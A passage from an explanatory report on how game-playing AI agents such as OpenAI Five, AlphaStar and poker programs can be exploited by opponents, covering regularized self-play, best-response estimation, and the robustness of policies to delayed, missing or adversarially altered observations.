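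The general-purpose methods performed about equally well, and none of the four specialised algorithms outperformed them, though two came close or matched them in some cases. PSRO, one of the specialised algorithms, trains a growing collection of strategies against each other. In four of the games, at least half of its settings in the first round had an exploitability between 0.98 and 1, which means a best response won virtually every match.

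These results are the strongest evidence against the simple claim that self-play cannot cope with hidden information. But the successful runs included regularization, a pull that keeps the policy from changing too far or becoming too predictable. A common form is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices random. The ward game shows why regularization works. If each side's rate of change includes a pull toward even odds, equal to its probability's distance from 1/2, the circle becomes an inward spiral. The spiral ends at p ≈ 0.615 and q ≈ 0.423, where the defender's exploitability is only 0.03. Some exploitability remains because the pull never stops. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the same limitation for MMD, one of the three successful methods, when the strength of the pull is fixed.

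*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) adds theoretical support with the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularized equilibrium. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

Regularization has to be the right strength. Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest average exploitability with entropy bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use between 0 and 0.01. OpenAI Five's default was 0.01, and its developers lowered it during training. In their tests, higher values early in training made the agent play much worse because its actions became too random. OpenAI's choice may still have been reasonable, because the effect of a given bonus depends on the size of the rewards and the number of actions,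 and OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step. However, OpenAI picked the value that raised the agent's skill rating fastest, which may differ from the value that makes it hardest to exploit.

Even the successful agents could still be exploited. The agents that Rudolph and colleagues trained with MMD had an exploitability of roughly 0.14 in the hidden-move version of tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of Hex. A best response would win about 57% and 60% of its games against them, counting draws as half a win. The best methods that store a separate strategy for every information state reached about 0.001 or less, but they cannot handle a game as large as Dota 2. Rudolph and colleagues add that four of their five games are similar, that other variants of the specialised algorithms might do better, and that exploitability was probably still falling when training stopped.

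Poor settings can produce far worse results. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained A2C, an older policy-gradient method, for 100,000 games with default settings. A best response to the trained agent won a total of 1.58 across the two positions in Liar's Dice and 4.78 in Leduc poker. A best response to an agent that picked its actions at random won 1.56 and 4.74, so by this measure the trained agent was slightly worse than random play.

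Later work has found two further difficulties relevant to Dota 2. One concerns GAE (generalized advantage estimation), the weighted sum of later surprises that OpenAI Five's training program used to credit actions. Fan and Farina showed that this sum stays noisy even if the network predicts values perfectly. In games with hidden information, good players keep choosing at random, and each later random choice adds a surprise unrelated to the action the program is judging. Their replacement averages over the choices the players could have made. In three games with 23 to 52 million information states, it lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of the usual methods.

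The other difficulty is that a strategic choice may take many actions to carry out. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a walk to three small games. To play rock, for instance, the agent had to reach a certain square on a grid in four steps, and it forfeited if it was not on a valid square when time ran out. The paper compared PPO trained with a pull toward completely random play to PPO trained with a pull toward a running average of the network's own past parameters. The table gives the average exploitability over 24 runs. The random-play figures use the better of two schedules for weakening the pull, and the running-average figures are for the averaged network. The games use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

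| Game | Pull toward random play | The same, with walking | Pull toward past average | The same, with walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs | 0.240 | 0.367 | 0.249 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game with four cards | 0.031 | 0.429 | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.032 |

In Goofspiel, the agent trained with the first method became about 14 times as exploitable when each bid required a five-step walk, although the strategic choices were the same. A pull toward random play encourages every action equally, including the many walks that lead nowhere. The running average reduced the increase in exploitability, and in rock-paper-scissors the agent did better with the walk than without it. In Dota 2, walking to a good ward position can take far more steps, so the problem is probably much worse there.

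Pulling an agent toward its past play can fail if that past is too distant. Savcı compared pulling toward a running average with pulling toward a copy of the policy that stayed fixed for 200 updates at a time. With the fixed copy, 10 of 40 runs collapsed into an easily exploited policy, while none of the 40 runs with the running average did.

### Why nobody can calculate OpenAI Five's exploitability

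To find an exact best response, a computer has to consider every possible course of the game. This is barely feasible for the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and impossible for the form without betting limits, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five. With only 8,000 actions at each step, a single hero has

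8,000²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁸'⁰⁰⁰

possible sequences of actions, before counting the other nine heroes or the random events in the game. Many of these sequences amount to the same thing, but no known method could reduce them to a manageable number. Lanier and colleagues describe even approximate equilibria for Dota 2 and StarCraft as out of computational reach.

Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat the agent. They freeze the agent's policy, which makes the game an ordinary learning problem with a fixed environment, and use reinforcement learning to find a strategy that wins as much as possible. Timbers and colleagues call this strategy an approximate best response. How much it wins is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, since the true best response might win more.

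In small games, where the true answer can be calculated, the method came close. Against the A2C agents, the trained opponents found 97% of the true total in Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc poker. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, the trained opponent won only 69% of what was possible against a player who always calls, which means matching every bet and never raising or folding. The search can fall short even against a trivially bad strategy, so a failed search is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

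Training an opponent also shows how hard a weakness is to find, which exact exploitability does not. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that loses to a single line of play. Both have the highest possible exploitability, since a best response always beats them, but an opponent would need far more training to beat the strong one. They also trained opponents that could exploit their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess and Go through self-play. Hidden information makes such weaknesses more likely, but agents can also have them in games without it.

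Tests against a fixed set of opponents do not measure any of this. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle agents, which exploit particular opponents' mistakes but remain easy to exploit themselves. In less than four days, people found a strategy that beat OpenAI Five ten games in a row in the Arena. It was, in effect, an approximate best response to the agent. Its success puts a lower limit on how exploitable the agent was, but a longer search might have found a strategy that won more often or was easier to copy.

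## Have players found such weaknesses in agents for StarCraft, poker and other games?

Professional players have beaten StarCraft II and poker agents by finding and exploiting the agents' habits, although the clearest StarCraft case is a single game. In poker, researchers have also measured how much an informed opponent could win, and it was far more than human players won.

### AlphaStar's two views of the map

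StarCraft II is a war game. In tournaments, two players each gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the other's buildings. As in Dota 2, fog of war hides much of the map, so players send out scouts.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human games and then trained against a league of other agents. Like OpenAI Five, it received lists of units and their properties instead of a picture. *AlphaStar* (2019) describes two interfaces, neither of which let the agent see through the fog. The raw interface gave it every visible unit on the map at once, as if fully zoomed out. The camera interface restricted it to what was on screen, and it had to use actions to move the camera.

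| | December 2018 | January 2019 | Public ranking, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | whole map | camera | camera |
| Training in the league | up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | the professionals TLO and MaNa | MaNa | players who did not know whom they faced |
| Result | won 10–0 | lost 0–1 | rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

MaNa, one of the world's strongest StarCraft players, lost all five games on 19 December 2018 to a version of AlphaStar that used the raw interface. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, because it averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional it played, and a version that used a camera later did almost as well in internal tests.

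Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argues that average actions per minute are misleading. Many of MaNa's clicks had no effect, such as those he made switching back and forth between groups of units early in the game. AlphaStar acted fastest in battles. In 15 recorded games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute during combat. AlphaStar reached almost 500 for at least five seconds in every game it won against MaNa, and it never misclicked. Seeing the whole map also made it easier for AlphaStar to fight in several places at once. MaNa, too, attributed his losses more to AlphaStar's control of its units than to its decisions.

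MaNa had little chance to study an opponent in the December games. DeepMind used a different agent for each game, so a habit he noticed in one agent might be missing from the next.

### The game that MaNa won

MaNa played the camera version of AlphaStar live on 24 January 2019 and won by repeating one manoeuvre. He loaded ground units into a warp prism, a flying transport, dropped them in AlphaStar's base and picked them up again before the defenders could catch them. The transport kept moving in and out of the fog, and AlphaStar marched its entire army home each time. AlphaStar never used its larger economy to finish the game. Meanwhile, MaNa built a stronger army with better weapons and attacked.

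A reader's comment below *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that AlphaStar could have stopped this by shooting down the transport with a single Phoenix, but instead chased it with three Oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units. In the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, another commenter noted that the agent answered the drops "perfectly consistently, which was exactly the problem". Once MaNa had seen the response, he could plan around it.

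Korzekwa considers three explanations: the camera, the shorter training, and a flaw that had been there all along. The camera probably did some harm. This agent seemed worse than the earlier ones at acting on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, which makes sense if it had to remember whatever was off screen. DeepMind internally rated the camera version above 7,000 points, but this is weak evidence that the camera did no harm, because the rating came from games against other agents. If few of those agents used repeated drops, a weakness to drops would barely lower the rating.

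Training time is harder to judge because the accounts differ. GamesBeat's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* reports that the prototype had played about 20 years of StarCraft, compared with 200 for the earlier agents. Korzekwa says it had half as much training as the agents that beat MaNa and about as much as those that beat TLO. The TLO agents lost 94% of their training games against the MaNa agents, so the extra week of training made a great difference. They still beat TLO 5–0, although he was not playing the race he uses professionally.

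Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most. Both are good explanations for why the agent was weaker overall, but they explain less well why its Oracles followed a transport they could not hurt. The agent had already found the transport, so a wider view would not obviously have helped. Later agents, with more than six times as much training, also failed to change tactics that weren't working. This makes a lasting flaw more likely than Korzekwa allowed, though one game is not enough to separate the causes. In a fair test, MaNa would try the same drops against equally trained agents with each interface.

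The case combines two kinds of blind spot. The rules hid the transport from AlphaStar whenever it was in the fog. But AlphaStar saw the transport arrive repeatedly and responded the same way each time, so the main weakness was that it badly modelled something it could see.

Like OpenAI Five with Shrapnel, AlphaStar initially lacked information that human players can see on the screen. Cloaked units in StarCraft II leave a faint shimmer, which an attentive human can notice even without being able to target the unit. DeepMind later added the shimmer to AlphaStar's input. The raw interface may then have given AlphaStar an advantage, since no human can watch for shimmers everywhere at once.

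### The Grandmaster version

DeepMind set tighter limits on the version of its agent described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, Nature, October 2019). The agent saw full details only inside a camera rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. If its own units could see an enemy unit outside the camera, the agent received only that unit's owner, its position and whether it was currently visible. It received information about cloaked units only if they were on camera. It could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds, and processing delayed each action by about 110 milliseconds. The agent also chose how long to wait before looking again, which was 370 milliseconds on average and occasionally several seconds.

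This agent still had some advantages over human players. Its input included information that people must infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy, and it could aim more accurately than a human at places off camera. AlphaStar's view of the fog was also far more detailed than OpenAI Five's. Its overview map marked which cells of a 128-by-128 grid were visible, while OpenAI Five received 10 by 10 tiles.

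AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts. It reached ratings of 6,275 with the Protoss race, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three put it in Grandmaster, the highest league. Vinyals and colleagues estimate the chance that a player with rating *r* beats one with rating *s* as

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO from 200 recent games. By that formula, the Protoss agent would beat TLO about 46% of the time, a long way from the 5–0 of the previous December. The race, the maps and the agent had all changed, so the tighter interface is only one possible reason.

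Such a rating is also weak evidence of what TLO could do after twenty games against the same agent. The anonymity kept opponents from preparing for AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They stopped an earlier round of games when the accounts were no longer anonymous. The final ratings are based on 30 further games for each race, far fewer than OpenAI Five played in the Arena.

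Players who later studied recordings of suspected AlphaStar games found odd behaviour. Korzekwa lists agents that walled themselves into their own base, crowded their army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, or stuck to a failing plan. Commenters also complained that the agents rarely scouted. An agent that doesn't scout misses information it could have found, much as OpenAI Five did with its badly placed wards. But players chose which suspected AlphaStar games to share, so strange games are probably overrepresented. The accounts thought to be AlphaStar's won 90 to 95% of their early games.

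### Bets between the sizes a poker program knows

In poker, the best-known weakness came from a simplification the programmers made on purpose. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share five public ones. In each of the four betting rounds, a player can bet any number of chips up to everything they have, which allows thousands of different bets in a single situation.

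The best poker programs of the mid-2010s worked on a smaller version of the game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes the usual method. Developers grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot or the whole pot, and calculated an approximate equilibrium for this smaller game. During a match, a translation program matched each real bet to the most similar one in the smaller game, and the poker program looked up its response there.

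Suppose that a program knows only those two sizes and rounds every bet to the nearer one. An opponent bets *x* times the pot as a bluff, with a hand that will lose if the program calls. If the program folds a fraction *F* of the time, the bluff earns on average

F − (1 − F)x

pots. This comes to zero when F = x / (1 + x), so a program that folds at that rate gives nothing away to bluffs.

| Real bet | Program reads it as | Program folds | It should fold |
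|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 of the pot | half the pot | 33% | 43% |
| 0.76 of the pot | the whole pot | 50% | 43% |

The opponent can now profit on both sides of the boundary. A bluff of 0.76 pots earns an average of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.12 pots. With a strong hand, the opponent bets 0.74 pots instead, and the program calls 67% of the time when it should call 57%. To find the boundary, the opponent can try slightly different bet sizes and note how often the program folds.

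Some programs choose at random between the two neighbouring bet sizes. If this one treated the bet of 0.76 as half the pot 41% of the time and as the whole pot 59% of the time, it would fold 43% of the time, which is correct. But if it calls, the real pot in the next round is 2.52 times its earlier size, while the program uses a strategy for a pot either 2 or 3 times that size. Further bets of unusual sizes can widen the difference.

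The strategy therefore never received the exact bet, because the translation program, acting as the encoder, had discarded that detail. It also received only the group that the program's own cards belonged to, not the exact cards. In the form of the game with fixed bet sizes, there is no gap between sizes to exploit, and by 2015 a program called Cepheus had essentially solved it.

### The matches of 2015 and 2017

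Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals in 2015, in the first match of its kind. It grouped cards and bets, and late in a hand it recalculated parts of its strategy by a method that did not guarantee a safer result. Over 80,000 hands, the professionals could vary their bets and see which ones it handled badly. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Claudico lost by more than 0.09 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Luck matters so much in poker that even this result was only on the edge of statistical significance, and it cannot show how much of the loss came from bet sizes.

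Professionals looking for flaws in an agent can easily mistake an unfamiliar choice for a bad one. In poker, limping means being the first to enter a pot and only matching the forced bet instead of raising. Standard advice is never to do it. Claudico limped with close to 10% of its hands, and *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) reports that it seems to have made a profit on those hands.

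In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four professionals. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and tried a range of bet sizes to find ones it handled badly. In the later betting rounds, Libratus calculated a new strategy during the hand, using the opponent's exact bet. In the early rounds, it still relied mostly on stored answers and on rounding bets to the nearest size it had stored. Overnight, a program ranked the gaps this left by how often the professionals had used a bet and how far it was from the nearest stored size. A supercomputer calculated answers for the most important few, and Libratus could use them the next day.

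Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, said that whenever they found a weakness, it was gone a day later. The repairs removed the advantage that people had against the frozen policy in the Arena. But Libratus was also stronger than Claudico to begin with, so the match doesn't show how much the repairs contributed to the win. Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide which parts of its own strategy to improve, and did not try to exploit their play.

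### How much an informed opponent could win

People can exploit only the weaknesses they notice, so Lisý and Bowling devised a measure that doesn't rely on people finding them. Their "local best response" roughly approximates a full best response, using a player that can consult the program's strategy but looks only one action ahead.

At the start of a hand, this player treats all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 pairs of cards before it removes those that conflict with the cards it can see. Whenever the program acts, the player asks how likely the program would have been to do that with each pair, and updates its belief:

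new π(h) ∝ π(h) × σ(h, action)

Here π(h) is the probability of hand *h*, and σ is the program's strategy. The player then compares its options on the assumption that nobody will bet again. For a bet of *a* chips into a pot of *P*, when it has nothing to match first, the expected gain is

U(a) = fP + (1 − f)[w(P + a) − (1 − w)a]

where *f* is the chance that the program folds and *w* is the player's chance of winning if it doesn't. Take a pot of 10 chips and a hand that wins a quarter of the time. Checking, which means not betting, is worth 2.5. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold half the time, and the player would win 20% of the remaining cases, the bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 3. So the player bluffs.

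Local best response is crude and can only underestimate the weakness. Against a player who always calls, a perfect opponent would wait for the last card and then bet everything on any hand more likely to win than lose. If both players start with 200 big blinds, this strategy wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round of betting, it won 49.

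Researchers tested local best response on programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In the 2016 contest, the top three programs were separated by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand in their matches with each other. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because the forced bets alternate between one big blind and half a big blind. Local best response beat the programs by several big blinds per hand, so against an opponent who knew their strategy, all of them would have lost far less by folding every hand.

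By comparison, four professionals beat Claudico, a similar kind of program, by about an eighth of what it would have lost by always folding. The professionals had to infer its strategy from its play, while local best response could look up exactly what a program would do with every hand.

Lisý and Bowling could also separate the effects of the two simplifications. Local best response won more when it used bet sizes outside a program's small game, but grouping the cards increased its winnings much more. Professionals may have concentrated on the smaller flaw, bet sizes, because it was easier to investigate. A player chooses the size of a bet and sees the reaction at once, but cannot see which hands the program has grouped together.

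Some programs lost to local best response, but DeepStack, which recalculated its strategy at each decision, beat it. A cleverer opponent might still have beaten DeepStack.

### Language models and a camera on the screen

Language models can play poker without fixed groups of cards or bets, because the text they receive can include the exact cards and chips, but they still have to choose unpredictably. If a model bluffs too rarely, or usually picks the same option when several look equally good, an opponent can exploit it just as the attacker exploits a predictable ward. In Werewolf, a game in which players argue about who secretly belongs to a small hostile team, Zelai Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that language models favoured certain actions because of biases from their training data, and used reinforcement learning to correct this. The finding is useful for deciding what to test, but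 it is weaker evidence of how well current models play, because models have improved enormously since.

Opponents can also exploit an agent more directly in Werewolf, because much of what it observes is other players' statements, any of which may be a lie. The rules hide who is on which team. A model that treats a confident accusation as true has observed the relevant fact, that someone made the accusation, but has interpreted it badly.

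A proposed match in League of Legends, which like Dota 2 has fog of war and wards, would test a model's sight more strictly. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk said he wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human team in 2026. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reports that Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with eyesight no better than a normal human's, and that the organisers would cap its reaction speed and clicking. T1, the winners of the last three world championships, replied that they were ready, and a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, offered to discuss the match, according to Sheep Esports.

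These conditions would deal with most of the complaints about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. Nobody would have to write code for each spell or missile, since anything a human can see would be on the screen. The model could still miss facts if the camera blurred small details or if it looked at the wrong part of the picture, and it could still respond badly to what it saw.

Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that Grok 5 was expected to launch in the first quarter of 2026. Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk's Grok 5 AI* (2025), dated 21 December, reported that a match between T1 and Grok 5 was still only a proposal and that T1's star player expected to win it. As of early December 2026, there was no reliable report that the match had taken place. A single match would be a poor test of exploitability unless T1 could practise against the same version of Grok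 beforehand.

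## How does a trained policy behave when its observations are changed?

A trained policy can lose much of its skill when its observations change, even if the rules of the game stay the same. How much it loses depends on what changed and how heavily the policy relied on it. In a few experiments, agents with less information were harder to beat.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose an OpenAI Five hero is walking past forest that its team's observer ward covers. Its observations could differ in three ways from those in its training. In the table, *E* is the encoder, *s* the game state, π the policy and *h* the hidden part of the state.

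| What changes | In terms of state, encoder and policy | In the forest |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder | π receives E′(s) instead of E(s) | a fault blanks the numbers that describe the ward |
| What the opponent does in view | E(s) is accurate, but the opponent brings about states that were rare when π trained | enemy heroes behave strangely in full view of the ward |
| The odds of what is hidden | E(s) is accurate and familiar, but the probability of *h* given the observations differs from training | five enemies wait there under smoke, which the agent's copies never did |

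Only a changed encoder makes the observation false or incomplete. An opponent who behaves strangely in full view produces accurate observations, but the policy has had little training on them. If the odds have changed, the observation is accurate and familiar, so a check for unusual inputs would not detect the change.

If the input never included a fact, as with Shrapnel at first, the policy learned to play without it, so its absence does not count as a changed encoder. Problems arise when human opponents use such an ability differently from the agent's own copies, because the odds the policy learned in training no longer hold.

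An agent can be robust to changes in its observations but fragile when the game itself changes, or the reverse. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that "robust reinforcement learning" often means robustness to changes in how the world responds to the same action, such as a game update that makes heroes walk faster.

### The worst case for false observations

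Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, work out how badly a changed encoder can hurt a fixed policy. They imagine an adversary who knows the true state *s* and shows the policy some other state s̃. The adversary must choose s̃ from a permitted set B(s), such as all positions within a sensor's margin of error. The policy acts on s̃, but the game continues from *s*. They call this model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. If the adversary always makes the most harmful choice, the policy's expected future reward in state *s* is

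V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to s′, *R* is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor. The false state appears only inside the policy because it changes only what the agent does.

A one-step example shows why this is hard to defend against. A hero stands outside a forest that is either clear or holds an ambush. Entering a clear forest earns 1 point, entering an ambush loses 3, and staying out scores 0. With accurate observations, the hero enters when the forest is clear and stays out otherwise. If an adversary can swap the two observations, the same policy scores 0 when the forest is clear and −3 when it holds an ambush.

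The hero could instead ignore the observation and enter with probability *g*. The expected payoff is then *g* if the forest is clear and −3*g* if it holds an ambush. No value of *g* is best in both cases, because the hero should always enter a clear forest and never enter one with an ambush. If a fraction *q* of forests hold an ambush, the average payoff is *g*(1 − 4*q*), so the hero should enter only if fewer than one in four forests hold an ambush.

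Zhang and colleagues prove that when an adversary changes the observations, some problems have no policy that is best in every state. They also show that acting at random can beat every policy that always gives the same response to the same observation. In an example with three states, the policy that is best under accurate observations earns no reward once the adversary swaps them, while random actions still earn some.

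An agent with memory can also defend itself by noticing when a new observation contradicts earlier ones. If one state always leads to the same next state, for instance, the adversary cannot convincingly show anything else. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to such agents and proved that, even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. It also gave the first method for computing near-equilibrium play from a given start. The method looked 12 steps ahead in the Atari game Freeway. For OpenAI Five, 12 steps are 1.6 seconds, so the method could not be used to compute its worst case over a whole match.

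There is also a guarantee for policies without memory. Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary can reduce the expected reward by at most

2[1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × R_max × D

where R_max is the largest reward in a single step and *D* is the most that a false observation can change the policy's action probabilities. This is helpful in short tasks. With the discount factor for a 360-second horizon, however, the limit is about 14.6 million × R_max × D. The loss could never exceed 5,400 × R_max anyway, since that is the gap between the best and worst possible totals. The guarantee therefore says something new only if false observations change the action probabilities by less than 0.04 percentage points.

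OpenAI Five's human opponents had far less power than this adversary because they could affect its observations only by playing the game. The formula is better suited to sensor errors, software faults and attackers with access to the input. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack on a trained agent's observations in Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, that brought its score down to −21, the lowest possible.

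### When an input disappears

Recent experiments measure what happens when a policy with memory suddenly loses an input. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026), a simulated robot arm defends its goal in air hockey. The arm's policy observes the puck for 100 milliseconds, and then the puck's position and a visibility marker both read zero for up to 400 milliseconds. Some shots come in pairs in which the puck disappears at almost exactly the same point but is heading for opposite sides of the goal. A policy without memory has to start with the same move in both cases.

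With the puck always visible, an agent with memory saved 99.6% of shots and one without memory saved 90.7%. When the puck disappeared for 400 milliseconds, the agent with memory still saved 96.9%, but the one without saved only 33.3%. In a separate run, the researchers erased the agent's memory when the puck disappeared, and its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%. Erasing the memory while the puck was visible had no effect. The agent therefore used what it remembered, which researchers cannot establish just by finding the information in its memory.

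Fan and Obst also trained smaller networks to copy this agent. One that received only the last ten puck observations, covering about 200 milliseconds, saved 86.0% of shots in the 400-millisecond gap. All the copies with a lasting memory saved about 98%, including one whose memory simply faded or carried forward what it had stored. Fan and Obst think such a simple memory was enough because a hidden puck keeps sliding predictably. They expect the task to become harder if the hidden object can change its behaviour, for example because an opponent is making decisions. A Dota 2 hero in the fog can change its behaviour in this way.

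Memory can also preserve errors. When Fan and Obst added random errors of about 5 millimetres to the visible puck positions, the copy with the simplest memory still saved 98.5% of shots in the 400-millisecond gap. A copy with a GRU, a more complex type of memory related to OpenAI Five's LSTM, fell from 96.8% to 92.9%. The experiment does not explain the difference. *CIVA* (2026) argues that an attacker should exploit the way memory preserves errors, since small changes to several observations can build up in it.

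*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) studied a setting closer to Dota 2. Two agents competed to collect food on a small grid, and each could see only a few cells around it. An additional network predicted where the opponent was going and gave the policy that prediction as a map of probabilities. After training, the researchers replaced the map with zeros and let the agent keep playing.

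With seven pieces of food scattered in thick fog, the agent's average fell from 3.33 pieces to 2.23 when it lost the map input. A comparable agent that had never received the map collected about 2.7. Losing the map was worse than never having had it because the policy had learned to depend on it. In thinner fog, where the agent could see more for itself, the average fell only from 3.50 to 3.02. These figures come from three training runs per setting, so small differences mean little.

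The zeros themselves may cause part of the damage. The probabilities in a map always add up to 1, so the policy had never received a map of all zeros. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that their test mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of a strange input. They could have separated the two by replacing the map with one from another game, which would look normal but contain no useful information about the current opponent.

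An input can also help during training without affecting the finished policy much. On a second map with five pieces of food close together and thick fog, agents trained with the predictions collected about half a piece more than agents trained without them. Yet blanking those predictions after training lowered the agents' average only from 2.18 to 2.13. If blanking an input has no effect, the finished policy hardly uses it, but the input could still have been valuable during training.

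### Late and distorted observations

With a constant delay τ, the policy receives a past state instead of the current one. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), this is

oₜ = sₜ₋τ

OpenAI Five's frozen record of an enemy in the fog is a special case of delayed observation in which the delay grows with every step. But OpenAI Five had trained with these frozen records and received the time since the last sighting, so it had a chance to learn how far to trust them.

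Policies that were not trained with delayed observations can do very badly when they get them. In *Homeward* (2026), robots acted on camera images and joint positions that were a quarter of a second old. Their success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points, partly because they repeated movements they had already made. The drop came from the age of the observations rather than the time lost. With the paper's own method for correcting camera images, success rates changed by less than 4 points when the robots paused for a quarter of a second before each decision, but fell by 38 to 70 points when they kept moving on old observations.

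Other policies cope well with missing observations. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) varied the probability that an attempt at a task would include them. As this probability rose from 35% to 70%, the success rate fell only from 48.4% to 46.2% on hard tasks and hardly changed on very hard ones. Agents can also cope with delayed observations. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) presents an agent that estimates the current state from late observations and handles patterns of delay that it did not encounter in training.

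The size of a distortion is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested a robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring the camera image changed it by 13%, but performance fell to a third of its normal level. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Blur probably removes the edges that the policy needs to find the battery, while a brighter image keeps them.

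Delay also lowers scores much more in some tasks than in others. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, agents lost about two thirds of their score, because a robot that corrects its balance too late falls over. Across 220 test conditions covering several kinds of change, agents trained for robustness scored 10.3 points more than standard ones under the mildest changes, but only 5.1 points more under the most severe. Chen and colleagues also found that methods did not reliably work best against the kind of change they were designed for.

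Few of these tests involve an opponent who exploits the agent's mistakes. One exception is *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026). Teams of agents fought small StarCraft II battles with random errors in the observed positions of all enemy units, and training for uncertainty improved their win rate in some settings. However, a human opponent can choose to mislead the agent just before an important decision, which random errors don't simulate.

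### Opponents who win by falling over

The idea of attacking a policy through ordinary play goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). The targets were simulated robots that had learned four games through self-play, including penalty kicks and sumo wrestling. The researchers froze each target's policy and trained an opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the target's training. The opponent's training program had access to the target's actions but not to the inside of its network.

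In one game, a humanoid runner had to cross a finish line while another humanoid tried to block it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while a specially trained one won 86% without ever standing up. It collapsed into strange positions on the ground. The runner, which received the positions of the blocker's joints, lost its balance and fell without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the numbers for the blocker's position with fixed ones from a typical starting position. They changed nothing else about the runner's policy. The table shows how often the runner won, counting any game the blocker did not win as a win for the runner.

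| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 53% | 22% |
| Specially trained blocker | 14% | 99% |

Changing the encoder so that the runner could not see its opponent made the runner do worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but raised its win rate against the specially trained blocker from 14% to 99%. The specially trained blocker evidently won only because the runner saw its strange behaviour, since it was too far away or too passive to stop the runner physically.

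A perfect reasoner never does worse, on average, with additional accurate information, because it can ignore what is not useful. A trained policy, however, may respond to an input even when the response is harmful, which gives an opponent another way to influence it. Adding the facts missing from OpenAI Five's input would therefore not necessarily have made it harder to beat. Its developers would also have had to make sure that it responded sensibly when opponents used those facts in unusual ways.

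Normal blockers beat the blindfolded runner 78% of the time, so the 99% does not mean that it was hard to beat in general. The specially trained blocker had learned to attack a runner that could see. An opponent trained against the blindfolded runner might have learned to beat it just by standing in its way.

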